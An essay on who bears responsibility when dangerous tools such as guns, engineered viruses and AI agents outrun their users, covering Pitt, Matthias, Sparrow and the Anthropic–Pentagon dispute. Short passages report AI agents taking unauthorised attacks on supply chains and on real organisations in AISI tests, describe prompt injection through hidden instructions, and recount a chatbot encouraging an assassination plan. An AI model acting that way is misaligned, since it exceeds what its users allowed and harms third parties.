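# Human control and responsibility when dangerous tools become more capable than their users

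## The question and the terms it turns on

Who should answer for the harm that people do with dangerous tools is an old question in ethics, law and public policy. A familiar answer is that a tool is only as dangerous as the person who uses it, so blame and regulation should fall on the user. The usual reply, made about nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and now artificial intelligence (AI), is that some capabilities are hard to control once they exist, either because the user cannot foresee or stop what the tool does or because nobody can take the capability back. Someone can accept parts of both views, for example by thinking that a murderer deserves all the blame for a murder but that punishing murderers will not keep a given weapon under control. Much of the disagreement comes from words like "user" and "control", whose meanings change from one technology to the next without people noticing.

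A rifle is the simple case. A manufacturer makes it, a shop sells it, and a hunter, a soldier or a murderer fires it. The shooter knows roughly what a bullet does to a body, picks the target, and can decide not to fire until the last moment. Nobody can call the bullet back, but its flight is over in seconds. Sometimes a bullet ricochets, a hunter mistakes a hiker for a deer, or a worn catch lets a dropped gun fire. Still, most of a shot's consequences come from a decision that one person made and understood.

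Suppose a laboratory alters an influenza virus to learn which mutations let it spread between mammals. Evolution made most of the virus, and the researchers who made the rest also use it, so its makers and users are not clearly distinct. Inside the safety cabinet, the researchers have a great deal of power over the virus because they can freeze it, grow it or destroy it. They cannot predict well what it would do outside, because that depends on further mutations, who meets whom, and how immune those people are. If it gets out, nobody directs its spread, even if a terrorist released it to cause harm. Stopping it takes vaccines, quarantines and the cooperation of millions of people who had no say in the experiment.

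An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and takes many steps towards it with software tools, without anyone approving each step. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives a simple example of an agent that finds the best train from Paris to London and books the ticket. One company trains the underlying model, another may build it into a product, and a customer types in the goal. The customer seldom knows what steps the agent takes. She can direct it through the wording of the task and through the accounts, files and money she lets it touch. She can usually stop it if she is watching, but this does not undo an email it has sent or a payment it has made.

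The steps can also take place outside a computer. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website on which agents advertise jobs for people, and reproduces an agent's listing for someone to bring "my human David" a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona. The site is opaque and some of its users call it a scam, so the listing is better evidence of what the software allows than of what agents commonly do.

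The *user* is the person or organisation that sets a tool to work on a task. The *developer*, or "maker" for physical products, is the organisation that designs and builds it. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the tool into service, for itself or for others, such as a bank that adds a customer-service agent to its website. Krook points out that ordinary agency, such as that between a landlord and an estate agent, has two parties. An AI agent always involves the developer as well, because the agent's behaviour depends on the developer's safeguards and standing instructions in addition to what the user types.

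One organisation can fill all of these roles. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents that OpenAI built, deployed on its own systems, and used for its own research. If one of those agents did harm, "blame the user and not the developer" would be meaningless, because OpenAI is both.

### Four powers under one word

"Control" covers four separate powers: deciding who has the tool, directing what it does, stopping it, and removing it from the world. People who disagree about whether a technology is controllable often have different powers in mind.

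A rifle's owner can direct it almost perfectly. States try to control who may have one, with very mixed success. Withdrawing rifles from the world is close to hopeless, because a rifle lasts for decades, a competent machine shop can make another, and private owners already hold hundreds of millions of firearms. People cannot direct a virus once it is loose, but they can lock it away and may come close to withdrawing it altogether. After smallpox was eradicated, governments gathered the known stocks of the virus into two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. That arrangement has mostly held, although forgotten vials turned up in an American government storeroom in 2014.

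Who controls an AI agent depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can refuse a customer, change how the model behaves, end a session or retire the model. The user has less control. She can direct the agent within limits the developer has set, and she can stop her own task. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters and run or alter them, so the developer gives up all four of its powers over the copies. The developer of a closed model also loses those powers over any copy made from stolen parameters. Two systems with the same abilities can therefore differ completely in who controls them, so it makes little sense to ask whether "AI" is controllable without saying which power is meant and who is supposed to hold it.

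### More capable than the user

A tool is more capable than its user at a particular task when it can do the task better or faster than the user can, so that the user cannot reliably judge the work by redoing it. A pocket calculator is better than nearly everyone at long division, and a crane lifts loads that no crew of labourers could, but neither raises much doubt about who is responsible, because a person makes all the choices by keying in the operation or moving the hook. An AI agent may be more capable than its user at the task and also choose the steps, and that combination is hard to fit into the old picture of tool and user.

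Tests can partly measure how capable AI models have become at cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed an attack on a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

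The test is easier than a real break-in. The networks are small, nobody defends them, and the model starts with a foothold inside, so AISI does not infer how these models would perform against a defended company. But the tester supplies the goal, and the model, unlike a crane, has to work out the steps and carry them out.

Mathematics gives a purer example of work that users cannot redo. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a Tier 4 score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 98% for the later model. There is a conflict of interest, since OpenAI funded the benchmark and, by Epoch's account, had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 problems then in the tier, along with their solutions. This access does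 not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 55% on the problems Epoch had kept back and 25% on the others, though there are too few problems to read much into the difference. Very few users of such a model could check one of its Tier 4 answers by working the problem themselves.

The broadest measure is the time horizon, used by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. An agent is therefore expected to fail half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. METR's newest results appeared on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information,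 writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

That growth is clearest where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. It adds that METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from clearly below it a year earlier, so the failure may be less complete than it sounds. OpenAI's internal figures are also uneven. In October its agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring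 training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from data of this sort that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents do in real work. He may well be right about the length of the tasks, but that matters less for responsibility, because the problem arises whenever a tool is more capable than its user at the particular task she has handed over. Agents' abilities are also so uneven that a user learns rather little about how an agent will do the next job from seeing it do one well.

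Skill at a task is also different from understanding what the user wanted. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives his opinion that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which was out by late November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but often misreads the request. This is one reviewer's impression and not a measurement, but a very able agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal can cause harm that nobody intended.

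### Misuse and unordered harm

*Misuse* is harm that a user intends and brings about with the tool, such as a murder with a rifle, the deliberate release of a virus, or a theft in which a fraudster instructs an agent to empty other people's accounts. *Unordered harm* is harm that no person asked for or intended, done by a system that chooses steps in pursuit of a task somebody has set. A rifle that goes off when it falls, or a virus that leaks through a torn glove, causes an accident rather than unordered harm, because neither is carrying out a task.

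In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime. In another, the user sets a lawful objective, and the agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime while pursuing it. The second scenario has already happened, if we leave aside whether a court would call the result a crime. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI has also disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber tests took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

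Some cases fall between the two. In prompt injection, for example, a stranger hides instructions in a web page or an email that an agent will read. The stranger intended the resulting harm, but the person who started the agent did not, and is closer to being a victim. It seems best to call this misuse by the stranger, who is temporarily the one using the tool.

A different difficulty arises when the tool helps shape the user's intention. Krook recounts the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion on the app Replika that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." Police later found him in royal grounds with a crossbow and arrested him. The plan was Chail's own, but on Krook's account the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went.

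The argument from user responsibility suits misuse, because a person chose the harm and others can blame them for it. For unordered harm, it has to rest instead on the user's carelessness in giving the agent that task or failing to watch it. The argument from control applies directly to unordered harm. It applies to misuse indirectly, through the power of withdrawal, because punishing one misuser leaves the capability available to the next.

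Those who hold the user responsible argue that tools have no intentions and that people decide whether and how to use them, so anyone who uses a tool wrongly or carelessly should answer for the result. They think restrictions on tools mostly burden the honest majority, and that the law should target harmful conduct instead.

People who emphasize control argue that some tools do things their users cannot foresee or stop, and that no one can recall some capabilities once they have spread. They conclude that the people who decide to build and release such tools must share responsibility, because that decision matters most and comes before any user acts.

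## The argument that people, not tools, are responsible

The best-known argument for holding users responsible is the American gun slogan "Guns don't kill people; people kill people." The slogan leaves out most of the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A tool has no aims of its own.
2. A tool does harm only when someone chooses to use it.
3. The user knows what the tool will do.
4. A free and informed choice to do harm makes the user responsible, and takes responsibility away from everyone further back, such as the maker and the seller.
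5. The law should therefore govern what people do and leave the tool alone.

The slogan amounts to little more than the first two lines, which is why it sounds hard to deny. In *Time to Re-Think a Bad Slogan*, the ethicist David DeCosse grants that a mass shooter chooses to kill and that nobody thinks the gun does the killing by itself. He objects that people repeat the slogan after a massacre to get guns, gun makers and gun laws out of the conversation. To do that, they need the claim that the shooter's choice clears everyone else of responsibility, and the slogan contains no argument for it.

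### Pitt's defence of neutral tools

Philosophers call the general form of the first line the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that a technology is morally neither good nor bad, and only what people do with it can be. Many people assert it in passing. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. But explicit defences are rare. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) singles out a lengthy 2014 defence by the American philosopher Joseph Pitt.

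Pitt concedes that people build things with ends in mind and that their values shape what they build. He denies only that any of these values end up inside the object. Ten years earlier, in *Ethical Colonialism* (2004), he had already written that attention belongs on the decision-makers and not on the objects, and that the values involved in designing, manufacturing and using a thing lie in people's decisions to do it one way rather than another.

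Pitt argues that if an object contained a value, we should be able to find it there by observation, and we cannot. His main example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. The political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses kept them low so that buses could not pass, which kept Black passengers away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt's argument does not depend on whether it is true. He asks which number on a bridge's blueprint, such as the height of the bridge or the depth of the roadbed, is the racism, and how we would tell. He makes a similar point about his university's football stadium, which is a symbol of prestige for the president and a step towards a professional career for the players. If the stadium contains values, it is unclear whose they are.

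Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, objects that Pitt has built the conclusion into his definitions. Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, and a bridge cannot endorse anything. Miller proposes instead that an object embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a function that carries that value, and those features have no other reasonable justification. Spikes on a city bench meet these conditions because they do nothing except stop people from lying down.

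Heyndels replies that nobody can describe a bridge or a bench properly without mentioning what it is for, and that ordinary research can establish what things are for. In the dispute about Moses, for example, historians argue from evidence about what he meant the bridges to do. The reply seems right, because Pitt looks for values among the bricks and pavement, where he would not find a function either, yet he would hardly deny that bridges have functions. Heyndels's argument refutes only the claim that no artefact could ever embody a value, so a hammer may still embody none.

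The outcome of this debate matters surprisingly little to the question of responsibility. Heyndels concludes that human beings are the proper targets of blame, including the people who create harmful things. Pitt directs attention to decision-makers, who include designers and manufacturers. Someone could therefore fully accept the value-neutrality thesis and still blame a gun company for leaving out a safety catch. Although the thesis supports the claim that tools have no aims, it gives no reason to think that a user's choice clears the maker of blame.

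### Tools change what people choose

Every deliberate shooting involves someone's choice, so, accidents aside, the claim that tools do harm only through their users is hard to fault. Critics reply that the tool affects which choices people make. The philosopher Evan Selinger argued in response to the gun slogan in *The Atlantic* in 2012 that a person holding a gun perceives a situation differently and starts to see other people as possible targets. Peter-Paul Verbeek, whom Miller quotes, similarly holds that the gun makes its holder "a potential gunman".

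Miller agrees with their conclusion about neutrality but doubts their argument for it. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, remembered feeling like a superhero and knowing that he would eventually pull the trigger. Both accounts are presumably true, so the experience of carrying a gun seems too variable to support a general theory. DeCosse makes a weaker claim that fits both accounts, which is that having a gun doesn't compel anyone to act but can help form habits, whether the careful habits of a hunting family or much worse ones.

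David Morrow argues, as the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies summarises it, that technology mostly works by making some actions take less money, time or effort, so people do more of them. A woman who lives three hours from New York may settle for her local theatre, then start going to Broadway once a fast train cuts the journey to less than an hour, even though her tastes haven't changed.

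Morrow counts a technology as neutral if it has bad consequences only when its users have vicious preferences or act out of ignorance. He thinks industrial fishing gear fails this test. Fishermen with rods would struggle to empty a bay, but a fleet of trawlers can do it, even though each crew only wants a good catch. The IEET's summary fairly questions this, since a fisherman who knows the stock is collapsing and keeps overfishing does deserve some blame. It also points out that cheaper technology can help, for instance by making it easier to monitor people and enforce an agreement between them.

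Murder takes a vicious preference, so a handgun is neutral with respect to murder on Morrow's own definition. But his point that tools can make an act easier still applies. Killing someone with a knife takes strength and closeness, and often leaves the attacker time to stop, while killing with a handgun takes one movement of a finger. Designers can also make killing harder again for particular people. Douglas Allchin's *Thinking about Technology and the Technology of 'Thinking about'*, a reply to Pitt, gives the example of a gun with a two-part trigger that needs adult-sized hands, which makes it harder for a child to kill someone with it, whatever we decide about blame.

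Luciano Floridi draws a stronger conclusion in *On Good and Evil, the Mistaken Idea That Technology Is Ever Neutral*. He argues that people always design a technology for some uses rather than others, so every technology is "double-charged", with a pull towards good uses and a pull towards bad ones that may differ greatly in strength. A Swiss Army knife and a bayonet are both blades, but their designers had different uses in mind. Floridi likens properly designed digital technology to the Swiss Army knife. He objects to companies that release a product to see what happens and use the small print to leave the risk with users, and he thinks gun makers do something similar. Which pull is stronger in a given product is an empirical question, though, and there is some evidence about guns.

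### Living with a handgun owner

In *Homicide Deaths Among Adult Cohabitants of Handgun Owners in California* (2022), David Studdert, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and his colleagues asked whether people who own no handgun are more likely to die by homicide if they live with someone who does. They followed 17.6 million registered voters aged 21 or over who owned no handgun, for up to twelve years, from October 2004 to the end of 2016. During the study, 595,448 of these voters began living with a lawful handgun owner. The team linked records of gun purchases to voter records, which show where people live, and then to death records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California adults who live with a gun owner face twice the risk* (2022).

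Homicide killed 2,293 people in the whole group. After statistical adjustment, people who lived with handgun owners died by homicide at 2.33 times the rate of people who did not (95% confidence interval 1.78 to 3.05). For homicide with a firearm, the ratio was 2.83. The difference was largest for people shot dead at home by a spouse or partner. People who lived with owners died this way at about seven times the rate of those who did not, though the interval is wide, from about 4 to 13. Of these victims, 84% were women.

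The overall homicide rate was more than twice as high in homes with guns than in homes without them. If guns merely replaced knives, homes with guns would have more shootings, but their overall homicide rate would be about the same.

Still, the study was observational, and the researchers acknowledge that the two kinds of household may have differed in ways they could not observe. A man who is already violent may be more likely to buy a gun, for example, or a family may buy one because somebody has threatened them. Most of the excess came from shootings, which is what we would expect if the guns caused it, but this does not settle the matter, because a man who was already violent would probably use a gun if he owned one. On the other hand, some people in the comparison group must have lived with guns that the records missed, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

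The study also provides evidence about whether a gun protects the household. Stanford Medicine's *Californians Living With Handgun Owners More Than Twice As Likely To Die* (2022) reports no evidence of fewer killings by strangers. The study estimated more such killings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Studdert concludes that guns have no protective effect, which goes slightly too far, because data on deaths do not include cases where a burglar saw a gun and left.

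The absolute increase in risk is small. According to the Los Angeles Times, for every 100,000 people whose housemate acquired a handgun, about four more died by firearm homicide over the next five years than would have otherwise. A defender of gun ownership can reasonably say that nearly all of these households did no harm of this kind, and a critic can reply that California has hundreds of thousands of such households.

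This suggests that the number of people who choose to kill depends partly on what they have within reach. It doesn't show that the gun, rather than the person who fired it, is to blame for a killing. But it weakens the argument that the law should follow from who is to blame, because legislators also want fewer people to die. They can hold a murderer fully responsible and still require a waiting period or a safer trigger, just as they can blame poisoners and still require child-resistant caps on medicine bottles. The slogan also doesn't settle whether a given rule is worth the burden it puts on honest owners.

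### Whether blame passes from maker to user

The claim that a user's free choice takes responsibility away from the maker is appealing because of cases like the kitchen knife. A shop sells a man a knife, he stabs his wife with it, and almost nobody blames the shop. But the shop is innocent because it had no reason to suspect him and knives are useful. If he had told the shopkeeper what he was going to do, and the shopkeeper had sold him the knife anyway, the shopkeeper would be guilty too, and the husband would be no less guilty.

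Blame has no fixed total, so two people who plan a murder together are not each half a murderer. People may think blame must be divided because compensation is. If a court sets damages at a million dollars, whatever one defendant pays reduces what the other owes. American law shields gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but that rule governs who can sue whom and doesn't settle whether gun makers are morally responsible.

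A maker never meets the customer, so it usually knows much less than the shopkeeper in this story, but it does know things about its customers as a group. A large gun company can be nearly certain that somebody will commit murder with one of this year's guns, although it has no idea who. That knowledge cannot be enough for blame, or every carmaker would be to blame for every drunk driver. The maker becomes blameworthy through a bad decision of its own, such as leaving out a cheap safety device or selling to dealers it knows to be crooked. Heyndels adds that failing to consider the possible harm is sometimes no excuse, because people who create new technologies for wide use have a heavy duty to investigate it.

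Users can fairly object that holding a company partly responsible for what customers do with its product lets the company interfere. It will want a say in what they do, and some customers have good reasons to refuse.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

This objection was central to a 2026 dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy that Anthropic had written for government customers. In September 2025 it demanded to be able to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic then agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to its later court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply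 chain label*.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each exception. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the guardrails they need do not yet exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make such systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted. Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon* reports that he objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considers it incompatible with democratic values. Amodei did not claim a say over particular missions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him as saying that the exceptions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

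In a statement quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, department spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department asked to use the model "for all lawful purposes", and threatened to end the partnership and label Anthropic a supply chain risk if the company refused. So neither side was proposing to build the forbidden systems at that point. They disagreed about whether the developer could set limits on a military user beyond those in law.

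Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, gave its practical reason in a November television interview reported in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that a supplier becomes a risk if the department and its contractors cannot use the product for what they need. He also described Anthropic's limits as much wider than Anthropic does, including bans on battlefield management and weapons development. His description conflicts with the petition's account of the final offer, though he may have been referring to earlier terms. A supporter of the department could add the democratic reason that voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company.

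The department carried out its threat. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, confirmed that the letter of designation had arrived on 4 March, and argued that the designation covered only work done directly under the department's contracts. The department had relied on two statutes, and the courts have split over them. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under one of them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that she did so because the statute concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, which does not include openly enforcing contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, stresses that her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

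On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers anyone who may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product. The majority held that Anthropic had done this by training restrictions into Claude, and that its motives did not matter. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates and on tasks that the model had reportedly refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the request was still pending two days later.

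The majority was interpreting a procurement law, but it relied on a fact that also matters for moral responsibility. Anthropic's decisions during training still affect what Claude does when an officer uses it. A rifle maker cannot build a rifle that fires at deer but refuses to fire at people. Anthropic can build something somewhat like that, so it can be held responsible if it decides badly. If it had dropped its limit on autonomous weapons while believing the model was too unreliable to pick targets, and the model had then picked the wrong ones, Anthropic would have shared the blame. The officers who deployed the model would have been just as responsible as if Anthropic had never had any doubts.

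This does not give Anthropic the right to make the final decision. A company and a customer can both act responsibly and still fail to agree. The company can refuse to supply a tool for a use it thinks is too dangerous, and the customer can go to another supplier if it dislikes the terms.

### What the user has to know

A hammer or a rifle has no aims, and its user knows well enough what it will do. Deliberate harm also requires a choice by the user, although the tool affects how often people make that choice. This is enough to make a murderer fully responsible for a murder, but it does not clear a maker who has done something wrong or show that the law should leave the tool unregulated.

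The claim that users know what a tool will do is the easiest to overlook because it is plainly true of a rifle, but it can be false even for simple products. In the late 1950s, doctors prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women for nausea without knowing that it caused severe birth defects. The women chose freely to take it, but nobody holds them responsible for the harm. People asked what the company had known and what it should have tested.

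When a tool outperforms its user, this kind of ignorance can become normal, and the argument depends almost entirely on the claim about knowledge. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons was largely about this, since an officer who cannot tell how reliably a system will pick its targets does not know what he is choosing when he switches it on. Similarly, someone who hands an agent a week's work in a field she cannot judge chooses freely, and may be careless in doing so, but does not know what the agent will do. Her choice is not informed, so even someone who thinks a free and informed choice clears the maker of responsibility cannot clear the maker on that ground here.

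## When a user can fairly be blamed

Someone who hands over work she cannot judge can plead ignorance if it goes wrong. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that we blame people only for what they do voluntarily, and that force or ignorance can make an act involuntary. If the wind carries a traveller away, he has not chosen where he ends up. A man who fires a catapult by accident while trying to show how it works did not know what he was doing. But Aristotle did not excuse all ignorance, and noted that lawmakers punish people for not knowing what they could easily have found out.

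Modern philosophers usually restate these excuses as two conditions. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she knew, or should have known, roughly what she was doing (the knowledge condition) and what she did was up to her (the control condition). She does not need to know the details. A boy who drops bricks from a motorway bridge can be blamed for breaking a windscreen even though he has no idea whose it will be.

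The best-known modern account of the control condition is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They describe Sally, who is driving a car with dual controls and turns right because she wants to. If she had tried to turn left, her instructor would have forced the car to the right. Sally could not have gone anywhere else, but she steered the car herself, and Fischer and Ravizza think that is enough to meet the control condition. They require that her way of deciding be her own and respond to reasons, so that a good enough reason would at least sometimes have led her to act differently. For more distant consequences, the events between her act and the harm must also depend on what she does. This requirement is easily met when someone fires a bullet, but it may not be met when someone uses an agent that picks its own steps.

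People often deserve blame even when they fail both conditions at the moment of the harm. A very drunk driver may not see a pedestrian or be able to brake in time. We blame him because, while still sober, he chose to drink knowing he would drive home. Philosophers call this *tracing*, because it follows the blame back to an earlier choice that met both conditions. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for drunken offenders, since they could have stayed sober.

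A drunk driver can't be blamed for an earlier choice to drink if someone spiked his lemonade. Even if he chose to drink, the risk must have been foreseeable at the time. Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that it often was not in the cases where philosophers trace blame back to an earlier choice. People also disagree about whether a drunk driver who gets home safely is less to blame than one who kills somebody, or just luckier, since both made the same choice.

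### Matthias and the responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a *responsibility gap*, a case of harm for which nobody meets these conditions. He starts from ordinary products, where the instruction manual transfers control from the maker to the operator. She can predict from the manual what the machine will do, so she is responsible for the results unless the machine departs from the manual, in which case the maker is. He thinks even a candle has an implicit manual. If a man burns his house down with a candle, that is his own fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

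A manual cannot reliably describe how a machine will behave if the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive stranded, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings since the sale, and nobody in the building could have predicted it either. Matthias argues that supervision does not solve the problem when the machine has information that its supervisor lacks or works too fast for her to follow. He also thinks that modern societies cannot do without such machines, and concludes that we will face more and more harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

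Matthias demands more prediction than responsibility requires. The maker cannot know that this executive will miss this meeting, but it can learn from tests how often its lifts leave people waiting, and it can add a rule that every call be answered within five minutes. In a footnote, he dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that the machine will make no errors, but the boy on the bridge has only statistics too. In another footnote, he allows that the maker might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning, but sets this aside as a different point. It is a case of tracing, and it closes much of the responsibility gap.

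His medical example has a similar problem. A program diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places without a pathologist, and its designers made it err towards false alarms because a missed cancer is worse. He concludes that it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for the false alarms. Yet the designers chose that kind of error knowingly and could justify it to a frightened patient. They escape blame because their choice was probably right, rather than because they lacked knowledge or control.

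The technology has also changed since 2004. Today's AI agents are hard to predict because their tasks are too open-ended for any set of tests to cover and because nobody can tell from their parameters how they will behave. Continued learning is seldom the cause, since most agents do not change their trained parameters while they work. The point about supervision still holds and is probably stronger now, because an agent that outperforms its user has an advantage over its supervisor. So the gap seems real but narrower than Matthias claims. It contains harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and that happened even though everyone involved had taken reasonable care.

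### Sparrow's three suspects

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow makes a similar argument about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot would be tried for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried in this case. He rules out the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

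He says the programmer is responsible if she was careless. But she may have warned the military that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the officers who use it anyway take on the risk. And the more autonomous the aircraft is, the more its choices reflect its own experience rather than her work, so blaming her would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

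The comparison with parents is weak. A developer can test the aircraft in ten thousand simulated battles before releasing it and hold it back if it does badly, which parents cannot do with a child. A warning that the aircraft makes mistakes also achieves little if it gives the officer no way to tell when. Still, Sparrow is right that the aircraft could bomb the soldiers even if the programmer did all of this well.

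Commanding officers are held responsible for artillery shells that land off target, because they accept that risk when they order their troops to fire. Sparrow thinks this stops being fair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, since the officer would then be blamed for a decision he did not control. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commander to control but too young to bear responsibility. He says nobody is responsible when child soldiers kill civilians.

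This seems wrong about child soldiers. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under fifteen and using them to fight. Prosecutors did not have to show that he controlled what each child did, because the crime was using them at all. Tracing supports much the same conclusion about an officer who launches a weapon that he knows, or ought to know, may massacre prisoners. Sparrow could reply that the prisoners' families still could not point to anyone who decided that those men should die, and he believes an army owes its enemies at least someone who made that decision. But the families of people killed by a stray shell are in the same position, and he accepts that the officer is responsible for the shell.

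His case against blaming the machine is stronger. To punish a machine, we must be able to make it suffer, and its suffering has to matter to us, so that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. Destroying an aircraft that feels nothing might satisfy our anger, but it would not be punishment.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that societies can hold AI agents accountable without settling whether they are conscious. One of its models is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, because the owner is often out of reach. A court could similarly seize the funds of an agent that has outlived its owner. This would compensate victims, which matters a great deal, but nobody thinks that a ship sold in this way deserves blame.

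### Attempts to close the gap

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. This would guarantee that somebody is answerable, but it is less clear that the person would deserve blame. A minister may resign over a scandal that she could not have prevented, and people may admire her for it because they don't think she did anything wrong. Similarly, a person who agrees to be responsible for a machine takes on a duty to answer for what it does, and perhaps to pay compensation, but is blameworthy only if it was reckless to agree.

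Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that responsibility is spread through the military chain of command. This fits how armies work, since one officer approves a weapon, another writes the rules for its use, and a third deploys it. If all of them were careless, all of them are to blame, but sharing responsibility cannot make an officer blameworthy who acted reasonably. Several reasonable decisions can still add up to a disaster, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and corporations had this problem long before learning machines existed.

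Other philosophers doubt that there is much of a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that we hold one another responsible in several ways, such as demanding explanations, and that these practices are flexible enough to cover new technology. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls the arguments against autonomous weapons incoherent because they claim that a machine makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. This objection seems hasty, since a four-year-old makes decisions of a sort and we don't hold her responsible for them.

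Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks people who worry about responsibility gaps to say more exactly when one occurs and why it would be so bad. The second question is hard to answer. Bridges occasionally collapse even though the engineers did everything properly. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller have argued that we can accept such failures from robots too, if the risk is as low as the technology allows and does not fall unfairly on a few people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that the argument assumes a standard of reasonable care, which engineers have for bridges but nobody has yet agreed on for AI.

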